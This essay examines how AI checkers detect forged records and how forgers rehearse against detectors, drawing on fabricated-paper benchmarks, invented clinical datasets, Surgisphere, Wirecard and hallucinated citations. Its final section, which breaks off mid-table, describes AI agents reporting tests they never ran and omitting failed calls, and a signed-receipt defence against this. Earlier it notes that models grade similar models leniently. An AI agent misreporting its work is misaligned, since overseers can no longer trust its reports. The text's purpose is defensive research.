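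Checkers may also find a planted contradiction because its wording stands out, without comparing it with the rest of the document. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used language models to create 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI conference papers. People who looked at 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences and that 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

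In the same study, AI review systems caught a smaller share of the contradictions that were further from a paper's main claims. The researchers measured this distance by mapping how the statements in each paper supported one another and counting the links between each contradiction and the nearest main claim. A forger can benefit from this weakness by altering a minor detail in a genuine set of records, as long as the detail is worth money.

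Natural contradictions are harder to collect. Selch and colleagues took 384 mismatches that reviewers had found in 353 papers and turned them into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were told that something was wrong and had to identify the error, how to fix it, or which two elements conflicted. The 21 models tested in 2025 included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released that year. The best model scored 53.9% and the worst scored 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

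Multiple-choice tests can also make a checker look better than it is. When the answers were in ordinary English, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right mismatch 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper being checked, apparently by using clues such as their length and phrasing. Selch and colleagues rewrote the answers in a uniform format, which cut the score to 34.0%. The rewritten test is fairer, but many of its questions involve diagrams, so it doesn't show how much harder natural contradictions are to find than planted ones in plain text.

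Another test, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), used whole papers about microbes and cancer. A person had found 13 contradictions, none of which made the papers much less reliable. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of the 13, and they found just one. GPT-5 also found five that the person had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three. If people and models overlook different contradictions, an insurer would catch more by using both. Newer models may also find more of the contradictions that people find.

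Sometimes neither side of a natural conflict is wrong. One dataset in *ConflictScore* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting evidence, contains web pages with opposing views on questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Two mechanics may similarly disagree about whether a bumper needed replacing.

### Recognising a conflict and finding it

Hossain and Karmaker also tested whether models have more trouble recognising conflicts or finding them. In the easiest task, the model saw two sentences and decided whether they conflicted. In the next, it received a list of relevant sentences from each text and had to match the ones that conflicted. In the hardest, it received both full texts and had to extract every conflicting pair. The table shows F1 scores for four of the models.

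| Model | Judging a given pair | Matching listed sentences | Searching full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 74.9% | 48.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.5% | 79.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.1% | 46.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 58.9% | 45.3% | 1.2% |

Gemma and Phi were almost equally good at judging whether two given sentences conflict, but Gemma was far better at searching for contradictions. An insurer that chose a checker by testing models on pairs of conflicting sentences could easily pick the one that is worse at searching.

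Some of the drop comes from how the researchers scored the answers. The easiest task had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right, while the hardest task also required the model to reproduce the right sentences closely. Language models produced the answer key, and people agreed with 83% of the conflicts in it. The tests covered only freely available models with up to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they don't show what the largest commercial models could do in 2026.

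Training Qwen-3-8B on about 17,000 pairs of texts with answers greatly improved its score for finding conflicts, raising it to 50.8%, slightly above the much larger Gemma's. A quarter of the training data was enough to reach 47.9%. An insurer with a large archive of investigated claims might therefore get better results from a small model trained on its own documents than from a larger general one.

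A checker can also be right that a document contradicts itself but point to the wrong sentence. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures evidence-finding separately from detection. The share of inconsistent documents in which a model finds the right evidence equals its recall multiplied by its success rate on the documents it correctly flags. If it flags 80% of inconsistent documents and finds the right sentences in 70% of those, it succeeds on 56% overall. The insurer needs those sentences because it can't ask the garage to explain a contradiction it can't identify.

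Tan and colleagues try to find more of the evidence by having the model search for inconsistent sentences, delete the ones it names and search again until it finds nothing more. The model then checks the sentences it named and discards any that don't seem inconsistent. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, both from 2024, this method improved the evidence on documents averaging about 37 sentences, but it wasn't clearly better at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. Deleting a sentence can also hide a second conflict. If the model deletes the date on a job sheet because it disagrees with the invoice, it can no longer detect that the date also disagrees with the delivery note.

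### Invented experiments that contradict nothing

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers about experiments that nobody had run. It invented the results and based the figures, tables and text on them, much as the garage's owner could fill in every document from one spreadsheet. Three OpenAI models released in April 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed and scored the papers.

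The researchers set two acceptance thresholds by running the same reviewers on 200 real ICLR submissions. They chose the strict threshold to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, and the lenient one so that a real paper scoring above it had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers. Across six styles of fabrication, the fake papers' acceptance rate at the strict threshold ranged from 32%, about the same as for real submissions, to 67%. At the lenient threshold, it ranged from 49% to 82%.

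Depending on the style, at least one model reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers. But reviewers often recommended papers they had flagged. o3 recommended 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged, and o4-mini recommended at least half, although o4-mini flagged so few that its figures are less reliable. A concern in the comments is of little use if the editor looks only at the score. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

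The researchers also had the models look directly for fabrication in 50 fake papers and 50 real ones, either as part of a review or as their only task.

| Model and task | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, with a review | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, with a review | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
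| GPT-4.1, with a review | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best result came from o3, which wrongly flagged nearly half the real papers. If 2% of submissions were fabricated, a paper that o3 flagged would have only a 3.6% chance of being fabricated.

Adding the integrity check to the reviews raised the share of papers with concerns from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the acceptance rate at the strict threshold from 28% to 44%. The comparison seems to have used the same mix of fake and real papers, so some of the additional acceptances may have been real papers.

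These reviewers are now old models, and they couldn't run code or examine the underlying data. Newer models might recognise more fakes from implausible results. But even a model that compares statements perfectly can't expose a forgery that way if the statements all agree, however many cross-references it contains.

Statements are consistent if they could all be true together, so the records of an experiment that never happened can still be consistent. To detect the invention, a checker has to know something beyond the records it is comparing, such as how similar results usually look. Tests for fabricated tables try to use this kind of knowledge.

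### Images that appear twice

Scientific fraud sometimes creates a different kind of conflict by using one image as evidence for two experiments. The same photograph can't show both the treated cells and the untreated ones. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 4,054 questions about fraud in scientific papers, most of them about manipulated images. The researchers created most of the examples, but 152 questions came from real retracted papers.

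GPT-5 came first with 56.15% on an index that rewards a high average and penalises uneven results, so the figure isn't its accuracy. It did particularly badly on disguised duplicates, which a forger can make in seconds by rotating, resizing or recolouring a picture. When it had to identify how someone had altered a copied image, its F1 score fell from 38% after one alteration to 17% after three.

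In some questions, the researchers changed a number or a trend in the text so that it no longer matched the figure, which is closer to an ordinary cross-record check. GPT-5 classified 60.7% of these questions correctly and o4-mini 66.3%. When the models had to identify the wrong sentence and correct it, they scored 27.4% and 32.2%, although on a different measure.

The artificial duplicates weren't consistently easier than the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49.6% on duplicates from retracted papers, about twice its score on the artificial ones, but GPT-5 scored 23.2% on the real duplicates and 33.3% on the artificial ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

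Forgers can also use AI to generate a new image for every experiment instead of copying an old one, which leaves no duplicates for a checker to find. GPT-5 correctly classified only 44.3% of the images that AI had generated or edited.

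## What happens when the forger runs the same checks first?

For less than $90, the garage's owner can run the same program as the insurer to compare the garage's 2,000 statements, then correct any contradictions in his invented repairs before sending in the paperwork. When researchers invented clinical trial data knowing which tests would be used on it, the tests detected 86% fewer signs of fabrication than before. A second checker helps only if it detects problems the forger's checker misses, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. The best evidence for a way around this comes from Olympic drug testing, where laboratories caught athletes years later with a test that hadn't existed when they gave their samples.

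### Forgers have long learned from critics

In *Forgers and Critics*, the historian Anthony Grafton calls forgery the "criminal sibling" of criticism. Scholars kept finding new ways to expose fakes, and forgers learned from them what a convincing fake needed. Sometimes the same person both exposed fakes and made them. Annius of Viterbo, who published a collection of invented ancient texts in 1498 to glorify his home town, also revived ancient rules for telling genuine sources from false ones. Erasmus exposed the supposed letters between Seneca and St Paul as fakes, and forged a treatise that he attributed to St Cyprian.

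Grafton thinks forgers eventually give themselves away because they can't help writing like people of their own time. Their contemporaries write the same way, so they are probably less likely than later readers to notice the signs.

### A rehearsal removes the penalty

In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe a modern version of the problem, in which forgers can get around a detector for fake images and video more easily as more people gain access to it. They calculate that a forger who can query a 99.9% accurate detector without limit needs only about 1,000 variations of a fake to get one through. This assumes that each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. If the detector reacts to something that all the variations share, they may all fail.

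The cost model from the van invoice shows why rehearsal matters so much. Suppose the forger has his own copy of the insurer's checker, and each draft has a probability q of passing. He makes 1/q drafts on average, at a cost of F/q, and submits only one that passes. His expected profit is

G − F/q

and forging doesn't pay when q ≤ F/G. The penalty P has disappeared from the formula because the insurer never sees the drafts that fail. For the $1,000 invoice that costs $1 to forge, the checker has to catch 99.9% of drafts even with the $4,000 penalty, instead of about 20%.

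Many forgers won't run the checks first. Leibowicz and colleagues sort people into those who can invent new ways around a detector, those who can probe one with existing methods, and those who rely on consumer apps. An employee who fakes a lunch receipt is probably in the last group, so a public checker may still catch him. But other people can build apps that help him evade the checker, as they have with "humanizers", which rewrite machine-written text to get it past detectors.

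Public checkers also help honest people. In the earlier example, genuine sets of records as large as the garage's contained 2.5 errors on average, so 92% of them had at least one. If honest garages ran a check that removed 90% of their errors, only 22% of their sets would still have any, and the insurer would have far fewer innocent mistakes to ask about.

### Invented clinical trials

The clearest test of what happens when a forger runs the checks first grew out of a disagreement. Andrea Taloni and two colleagues had GPT-4 invent a trial comparing two kinds of cornea transplant, and a news report in *Nature* suggested that any researcher could now easily make up patients. Matthias Wjst's blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, argued that a credible dataset is much harder to make.

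Wjst ran what he called a "quick & dirty" script and found seven flaws in the table. It had no missing values, which he considered impossible in a real trial, and some of its entries for patients' eyes made no sense. Names didn't match the patients' sex, too many patients were 17, and elective operations fell on weekends. Eyesight scores took only five different values, and the later digits of some measurements weren't random enough.

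Wjst then joined Taloni's team for a larger study, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). The team had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They ran 304 tests, about 25 per dataset, and 103 (33.9%) found a sign of fabrication. The table shows the most notable kinds.

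| Flaw | Number found |
|---|---|
| Patient's name didn't match the recorded gender | 12 |
| First visit took place at a weekend | 12 |
| Almost no correlation between measurements (r below 0.1) | 12 |
| Age calculated wrongly | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shape | 6 |
| Values not spread evenly enough | 4 |

Wjst had found several of these same mistakes in the earlier dataset. GPT-4o evidently didn't avoid them unprompted, so a known test can still work against a forger who doesn't account for it.

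The researchers then built a customised version of GPT that took account of these findings, had it make 12 more datasets and repeated the tests. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found a sign of fabrication, a drop of 29.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 23.5 to 35.1). Four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic, while the other eight still had suspicious distributions or other problems. The headline from the science news service Scimex, *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, therefore fits the four that passed better than the eight that didn't.

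However, a forger needs only one dataset that passes. If a third of forged datasets pass the checks, he can test each one himself and discard the failures until one passes, which takes three attempts on average.

The result partly supports Wjst's original doubts. Making convincing datasets took a special tool, built by people who knew what forensic analysts look for, and most of its output still failed. But they had to build it only once, and anyone who has such a tool can request another dataset without knowing any statistics.

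All 24 datasets were fake, so the study doesn't show how often real trial data would fail the same tests. Many statistical tests use a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine data. If all 304 tests used that threshold, genuine datasets would produce about 15 flags, roughly as many as the improved fakes. But real data should almost never fail some of the tests, such as the one that compares names with gender.

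The study also checked the improved datasets with the same tests that had guided their design. It therefore shows how much less a test can detect once a forger knows about it, but not whether the fakes would have passed a test their makers hadn't thought of. Wjst introduced the paper in *Fighting AI with AI*, a post on his blog Science Surf, as a way to recognise fraud, but the paper's list of flaws is equally useful to someone who wants to remove them.

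### Ledger entries that look ordinary

Researchers considered similar attacks on accounting before ChatGPT existed. Auditors use software to search a company's journal entries, the individual postings in its books, for warning signs such as postings outside office hours or repeated changes to a supplier's bank account. In *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on a year of a company's postings, 307,457 lines. The network learned to compress each entry into two numbers and rebuild it from them, and could then generate new entries that resembled real ones. A second network scored how well an entry fitted the usual pattern. The forger in this scenario couldn't see the auditor's software, but he could use the second network to check his entries himself.

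In one example, the company required special approval for invoices above $25,000. The program split a $47,632.45 posting into five smaller ones. In another, a payment of $8,920 would have stood out because the company seldom used that account, so the program added 15 similar payments to make the account look busier.

Both tricks leave traces an auditor could find. The five postings still add up to $47,632.45, and the 15 invented payments should appear on a bank statement. Schreyer and colleagues describe their examples as initial evidence and don't measure how often such entries would get past an auditor's software.

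Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the software. *AuditCopilot* (2025) reports that language models can flag suspicious entries about as well as older machine learning methods, and can also explain their choices. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) point out that standard tests look for known patterns and produce very long lists of entries, and they try to shorten these lists by adding machine learning. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) examines which kinds of anomaly end up on a list of fixed length. It also describes a public ledger, with the anomalies already marked, on which researchers can compare detectors and a forger could practise. There still seems to be no published estimate of how often entries adjusted in advance escape detection.

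### When both sides have the same blind spots

Suppose the garage's owner, who gets 1% of his 500 cross-references wrong, uses a program that finds 90% of the errors and then corrects them. That leaves 0.5 errors on average instead of five. The insurer then runs an equally good program. If the two programs' blind spots are independent, the insurer's program notices 90% of the remaining errors, and its chance of finding at least one is

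1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9)⁵⁰⁰ = 36%.

Without the owner's check, it would have been 99%. If both sides use the same program and it always gives the same answers, the insurer finds nothing.

Real programs probably fall in between. The next table shows the penalty needed to deter the owner if forging costs almost nothing and one error is enough to catch him.

| Share of the remaining errors that the insurer's program notices | Chance of finding at least one | Penalty needed |
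|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 1.8 times the gain |
| 50% | 22% | 3.5 times the gain |
| 20% | 9.5% | 9.5 times the gain |
| 0% | 0% | No penalty is enough |

When the owner didn't check his own work, a penalty of about 1% of the gain was enough to deter him. He can also run a second program before submitting. If its blind spots are independent too, he is left with an average of 0.05 errors, and a third independent program gives the insurer only a 4% chance of finding an error.

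Two checkers can miss the same errors even if they use different language models. If both use the search from the earlier retrieval example, neither will find the 20% of conflicts that search misses. Even if their models are independent and each recognises 90% of the remaining conflicts, the insurer has only a 30% chance of finding an error in the owner's corrected set. An equally good but independent search would raise that chance to 64%.

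In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the similarity among accurate models, since two models that give the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

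*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When models graded one another's answers, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. An insurer's model might similarly be too lenient with records that a related model has already approved.

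Models also make similar errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

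Instead of taking a majority vote, an insurer could look into every conflict that any of the 15 models reports. That would make better use of the models' differences, but the insurer would also have to deal with false alarms from all 15. None of these studies measured missed contradictions in records, so they can't show which row of the table is realistic, though they do make the first row look optimistic.

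### Secret tests, private data and limited attempts

The insurer can keep some of its tests secret. Something tuned to known material can do badly on unfamiliar material, as a Facebook-funded competition to build deepfake detectors showed. Leibowicz and colleagues report that the entry with the best results on videos made by Facebook was about 83% accurate on those but only 57% accurate on videos from real users, and came 905th. This is only indirect evidence that forgeries tuned to known tests would fail secret ones, because the competitors were building detectors, not forgeries. The result also shows that even a secret detector may do poorly on kinds of fakes it hasn't encountered.

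The forger also learns from every rejection. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggest saving the best detectors for the most important cases, and explain that a response reveals less if it is delayed and doesn't identify the offending item. But an honest garage needs to know what is wrong with its invoice to correct it. Too much secrecy would also leave fewer researchers able to improve the detectors.

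Private reference data may be harder for a forger to work around. The insurer has invoices from many other garages and knows how long they usually take to fit a bumper. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, CluePoints SMART, that compares patient data from the different sites of a clinical trial. Someone inventing patients at one hospital normally can't see what the others have recorded. The US drug regulator signed a three-year agreement with the program's maker in 2024, which shows official interest but not how many forgeries the program catches. Comparing sites can't help when a trial has only one. Private data would also do little against the forger Schreyer and colleagues imagine, who works for the company being audited and can read the ledger the auditor will receive.

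Limiting resubmission lowers a forger's chance of success. If a third of forged datasets pass, a forger has a 33% chance of success with one attempt, 70% with three and 98% with ten. But the limit doesn't help if he can test his forgeries elsewhere. An insurer that uses a commercial model with an easily guessed prompt can restrict what claimants submit, but it can't stop them from testing the same documents on the same model at home.

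### Random audits

Knowing how an insurer picks claims for random audits helps a forger little, because he still can't know whether it will pick his. Suppose a thorough audit exposes 90% of forged claims, and the penalty for a false $1,000 claim is $4,000 on top of the denied payment. The insurer then has to audit about 22% of claims to deter forgery, even if its cheap checks catch nothing. If a caught forger loses only the payment, even auditing every claim isn't enough to deter forgery.

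Thorough audits can find problems that cheaper checks miss. According to Mo and colleagues, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, and found false data in 44% of them. That result doesn't show whether the prospect of an audit deters anyone, or whether the method would work as well on data a forger had already tested. *Scientific slop* argues that forensic researchers are in an arms race they are "structurally positioned to lose", because AI can produce realistic noise cheaply while proper verification often needs raw files, instruments or biological samples. Mo and colleagues agree that any single kind of check gets weaker as forgers adapt, but think several kinds together can still help decide which trials people should examine. Neither paper measures how fast forgery or detection is improving.

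### Testing again years later

A forger can't try a forgery against a test that hasn't been invented yet. Olympic officials store athletes' samples for this reason. The International Testing Agency (2022), which runs drug testing for the Olympics, reanalysed 2,727 samples from the 2012 London Games and sanctioned 73 violations. Most involved anabolic steroids and were found with a test that wasn't available in 2012. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals. For the 2008 Beijing Games, German Sport University Cologne's *IOC - Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012* lists 65 cases from 1,053 reanalysed samples.

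The officials chose samples they considered high-risk, so these rates don't apply to all athletes. The Committee avoids publishing exactly which sports and countries it retests, because it believes unpredictability discourages cheating. The results are good evidence that retesting catches people who passed the original tests, but weaker evidence that it deters cheating.

A forged invoice contains only what the forger and his software put there, unlike an athlete's sample, which contains chemical traces the athlete couldn't remove. A future detector might recognise traces left by a particular image generator, if the insurer has kept the original file and not just a compressed copy. A well-made table of invented numbers may contain nothing for a later detector to find.

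New tests can still raise suspicions about clinical trial numbers published long ago. Mo and colleagues describe a method that checks whether a trial's treatment groups differ at the start by about as much as random assignment would produce. When applied to 5,087 trials, it flagged about 1.6% of those that journals hadn't retracted. It also highlighted three researchers who had several retracted trials. An improbable result doesn't prove forgery, but an institution can use it to decide which raw data to request.

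Late detection doesn't undo all the harm a forgery causes. Journals take about 34 months on average to retract a paper, and only 5% of the medical reviews that relied on retracted trials were later corrected. An insurer can recover more easily, because it can ask for its money back. If it re-examined 40% of old claims with a tool that caught half the forgeries, it would reach the 20% catch rate needed when the penalty is $4,000. But re-examination works only if the insurer can still find the claimant and make him pay, and if he worries when he files the claim about a penalty that may be ten years away.

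## What does comparison with records the forger does not control add?

The garage's owner can make his 200 documents agree with one another, and he can revise them at home until the insurer's program finds nothing. But he can't make them agree with the parts supplier's sales ledger, because he can neither read it nor change it. If he invented an order for a bumper, the ledger has no matching sale. Such comparisons have exposed frauds far larger than a van claim, and software has made some comparisons almost free. They work only if the source is independent of the forger, the checker can get an answer from it, and the forger doesn't control how the answer arrives.

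### Why the forger can't rehearse

A forger with his own copy of the checker can discard failed drafts without risking a penalty. He can't privately test an invoice against the supplier's ledger, so he learns whether it passes only after submitting it, when failure brings the $4,000 penalty. The catch rate needed to deter him from forging the $1,000 invoice therefore falls from 99.9% back to about 20%. If suppliers always answered truthfully, the insurer could deter him by checking one invoice in five with the supplier.

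The protection is weaker when the forger can see the outside data, even if he can't alter it. For example, he can't change official statistics, but he can look them up and choose figures that fit.

The source must also be independent. Suppose that garages are in on the fraud in a fifth of all forged repair claims. Phoning every garage would catch the other 80%, but this high detection rate wouldn't deter a claimant whose garage is helping him, because he knows the call won't expose him. The insurer would have to ask someone else, such as the parts supplier. Even an honest source may not be independent. A company register mostly contains what companies have filed about themselves, so it may confirm the existence of a garage that a forger registered last month.

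### Surgisphere

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying on COVID-19 patients. The data came from Surgisphere, a US company that claimed to have patient records from 671 hospitals. In Free Range Stats' *A peer-reviewed study that probably used fabricated data* (2020), a statistician challenged the company to name the hospitals.

Surgisphere's agreements supposedly prevented it from identifying the hospitals or even their countries, so the study gave figures only by continent. But Australia is both a country and a continent, which made its figures easy to check. The statistics blog StatsChat (2020) noted that the study included 609 hospitalised patients at five Australian hospitals by 14 April, although the national total given in a newspaper interview on 10 April was 263. RACGP's *Questions over WHO decision to pause global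 hydroxychloroquine trial* reports that Surgisphere also had more Australian deaths by 21 April (73) than Johns Hopkins University had counted nationwide (67).

The researchers replied that they had put one Asian hospital on the wrong continent and that only 63 of the patients were Australian, which removed the conflict with the national total. A forger can make the same kind of adjustment before anyone complains, and could now use software to keep his figures below the official total for every country.

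The hospitals' answers were harder to reconcile with the study's data. According to StatsChat, *The Guardian* contacted seven hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney that would have had to take part to produce the Australian figures. All seven denied taking part and said they had never heard of Surgisphere. In Menzies' *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, one of the researchers who challenged the study says that the head of Australasia's infectious diseases society asked the big hospitals, and none had supplied any data.

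Australia had few COVID-19 patients and a small number of large hospitals, so a few calls covered most of the possibilities. In a larger country, Surgisphere could have replied that other hospitals had taken part. With a list of names, however, the size of the database would hardly have mattered. If a share f of the hospitals on a long list are invented and a checker calls m of them at random, the chance of reaching at least one invented hospital is about

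1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If a tenth of the records are invented, seven calls expose the fraud 52% of the time and 22 calls expose it 90% of the time. If all of them are invented, one call is enough.

Critics also found statistical problems. The *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel* objected that patients and outcomes varied too little between continents. It also noted that the average daily dose was 100 mg above the US regulator's recommendation, although 66% of the data came from North America. A forger could correct these flaws in advance, but could not change the hospitals' answers.

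A second paper based on Surgisphere's data, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had similar problems. The tropical medicine research unit MORU says that the paper claimed more hospital patients in the UK and Turkey than those countries had. Both journals retracted their papers on 4 June, 13 days after *The Lancet* had published its study. According to *COVID-19 therapeutics*, *The Lancet* retracted its paper because the authors could not complete an independent audit of the data. That lack of access isn't a finding of forgery, but it may be reason enough for a journal not to rely on a paper.

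### Wirecard

A bank's confirmation can itself be forged if the forger controls how it reaches the auditor, as apparently happened at the German payments company Wirecard. The company claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, couldn't obtain sufficient evidence of the money and that someone had apparently supplied false confirmations of the balances. Both banks said Wirecard wasn't a customer and the documents were fake. On 22 June, Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

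EY had seen evidence of large bank balances in earlier years too. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee to check money Wirecard said it had at the Singapore bank OCBC, and didn't ask the bank directly.

A bank letter that reaches the auditor through the company is just another record the company could have forged. For outside confirmation, the auditor has to ask the bank, using contact details that didn't come from the company, and the bank has to reply directly to the auditor. Generative AI makes this distinction more important, because it can produce a convincing bank letter in seconds and may also help a forger answer the auditor's emails, but it can't add €1.9 billion to the bank's own ledger.

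### A hundred citations to papers that don't exist

A citation is a record that offers another publication as evidence, and no one needs permission to check whether that publication exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 false citations from 53 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. GPTZero had found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with a program that looked up each citation on the web and in academic databases. GPTZero's staff then checked the citations it flagged.

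| Main problem | Citations | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | Search for the publication |
| Mixture of real and false details | 27 | Compare every detail with the real publication |
| Link or identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | Follow the link and compare the title and authors |
| Unfinished template | 2 | Read the citation |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | Search for the title |

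Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, and they missed even a citation to "Firstname Lastname and Others". They probably didn't check the references at all, so it didn't help that checking them would have taken little effort.

A superficial lookup would also miss some of these citations. Besides the four in the table, Ansari found 29 others with a mismatched identifier as a secondary problem, so about a third of the citations might pass a program that only checked whether the link worked. One mixed citation named a real paper but left out two of its authors, added someone else and gave the wrong conference. It would have passed a search for the title alone, because the paper exists.

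The finding Ansari emphasises, that every citation combined at least two kinds of deception, is weak because he classified them all himself and gave each one a primary and a secondary category. The study can't show how many false citations a lookup misses, since a lookup found all 100. It also doesn't show why the false citations were there. Ansari attributes them to language models but can't tell whether the researchers meant to deceive anyone.

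In one case, the outside evidence was also wrong, because an early version of another paper contained the same false citation, which its authors later corrected. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the citation from that paper, though a researcher could also have copied it. Either way, the two papers aren't independent sources, and a program that treated any mention on the web as confirmation might have accepted the citation.

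A checker can confirm that a publication exists by matching a few fields, but determining whether it supports the claim is much harder. The checker needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim as written. For example, a paper might claim that a drug helps people when the cited study found that it helped mice, or that it helped people only at a high dose. Even if the citation is accurate, the study could be wrong. Similarly, a directory can confirm that the garage on the van invoice exists, but not that it did the repair.

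Ansari recommends that conferences automatically look up every citation in a submitted paper. That would probably remove most invented references, whether deliberate or careless. But a forger can run the same search and cite a real paper that doesn't support his claim, and GPTZero's program wasn't designed to catch that. So the lookup makes the forger do a little more work, but it leaves reviewers with the kind of false citation that takes longest to check.

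### Zurich's linked data

An insurer can compare a claim with records from other companies without phoning anyone. In October 2025, Zurich UK announced a platform from the analytics company Quantexa that links a claim to an industry database of past claims, a register of known insurance fraud and public company records (*Zurich strengthens its fraud defences with real-time AI, connecting industry-wide claims data*, 2025). TechRadar also lists the credit agency Equifax as a source.

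A claims handler enters the details as usual. The platform picks out the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors involved and looks for other claims, policies or warnings connected to any of them. It gives the handler a risk rating, and the handler decides whether to refer the claim to the fraud team. If the van owner has already claimed for the same bumper from another insurer, the platform might find the earlier claim. He can't remove that claim, and he can't see whether the garage or solicitor he chose appears in other suspicious claims.

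*Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that the insurer found 4,359 fraudulent claims over 12 months. TechRadar attributes the detection of £17.9 million of the £109.3 million, or 16%, to advanced analytics and AI, but doesn't say how much of that depended on outside data. A separate estimate is that one in five fake claims had AI-made evidence. Those claims could overlap almost completely or hardly at all with the ones found by analytics and AI, so the figures don't show whether linked data is good at catching AI-made forgeries.

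*How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (Hughes, 2026) reports that detection rose by about 20% across motor and casualty claims after Zurich introduced the platform. Celent (2026), a consultancy that gave Zurich an award for the project, reports that the platform identified £4 million of additional fraud in its first nine weeks. Both results are promising, but neither has a comparison group, so detection may have risen because more people attempted fraud.

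Zurich's earlier totals are a reason for caution. Zurich UK's *Property insurance fraud leaps by a third* (2023) reports that the insurer prevented £71.5 million of fraud in 2022. In 2024, Zurich detected about £260,000 a day, or roughly £95 million over the year. The total rose by about £23 million in the two years before the platform and by about £14 million afterwards. If the figures cover the same kinds of insurance, the total didn't rise faster once Zurich had the new system, although it might have risen more slowly without it.

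Linked data is also better at catching some forgers than others. A gang that stages accidents has to reuse people, addresses or vehicles, which leaves connections to find. Someone who adds an AI-generated crack to a photo of his own van may have no suspicious connections. Zurich says it can process a claim faster if the rating is clean, so this claimant might be paid sooner.

### Signed receipts for AI agents

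An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools for tasks such as searching emails or running tests. It can report on tests it never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes checking the agent's report against a log that the model can't write to.

In Basu's system, NabaOS, the model only asks for a tool. Separate software, called the runtime, runs it and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some key facts from the output. The receipt also contains a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The runtime then signs the receipt using a secret key:

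signature = HMAC(receipt number, tool, input hash, output hash, time; secret key).

HMAC is a standard method for calculating a code that nobody can feasibly produce without a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't make a valid receipt for a test that never ran. If it reports five emails from Alice but the receipt records three, the software flags the difference. Every call produces a receipt, so a checker can also find calls that the model left out of its report, such as nine failed attempts before the one that succeeded.

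Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages. He planted an error in 1,200 of them, 200 for each of six error types, and left the other 600 clean. The table compares NabaOS with a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the agent's response.

| Planted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
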